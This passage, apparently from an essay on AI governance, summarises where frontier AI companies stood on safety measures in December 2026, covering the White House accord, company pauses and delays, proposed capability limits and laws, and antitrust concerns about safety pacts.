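By early December 2026 the companies had agreed on some safety checks and had proposed much more.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Six companies signed a voluntary accord |
| Evaluators placed inside companies | Anthropic and OpenAI committed themselves |
| OpenAI's pause in training and testing its most capable models | Carried out in September by OpenAI alone |
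| Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | Under way, by Anthropic alone |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next | Proposed as a law by Amodei |
| Limits on how far AI may surpass people | Proposed by OpenAI |
| An agreement between the United States and China to slow down | Proposed by Amodei |

Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Trump called it morally binding, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new legal requirements. The accord sets no limit on how fast its signatories may develop AI, but it commits them to regular meetings, which should help them notice and respond to each other's behaviour.

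On 30 November both leading companies asked for such limits. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that developers must show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they want common standards so that a cautious company doesn't lose ground, as OpenAI says it did during its September pause. Amodei asked for laws in his second essay, published the same day. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he argues that self-regulation isn't enough because one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public, and he describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

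A law with heavy enough penalties could take the companies out of the dilemma, as Hobbes's sovereign would. But the American government thinks it is in a race too. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Amodei, who rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's first proposal an attempt to hold China back.

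Rivals who agree to hold back without a law requiring it may be breaking competition law. In November, Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) advised companies on this risk in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. Courts have good reason to be suspicious, since companies can enforce a pact to slow down for safety in the same way as a cartel to protect profits. According to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Altman said in September that companies needn't wait for an exemption before giving the public more assurance about safety.

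The autumn's events are therefore only a weak test of step 1. Anthropic and OpenAI each accepted a delay, but each attributed it to its own safety work rather than to the other company's actions. Companies also kept releasing advanced models after the September appeals, but they had made no agreement to stop. The closest thing to a first cooperative move is OpenAI's decision, reported by NDTV Profit, to publish its models' perplexity scores, which measure how well a model predicts text and are commercially sensitive. OpenAI is offering something small before risking anything larger, much as a vampire bat grooms a stranger before sharing blood with it.
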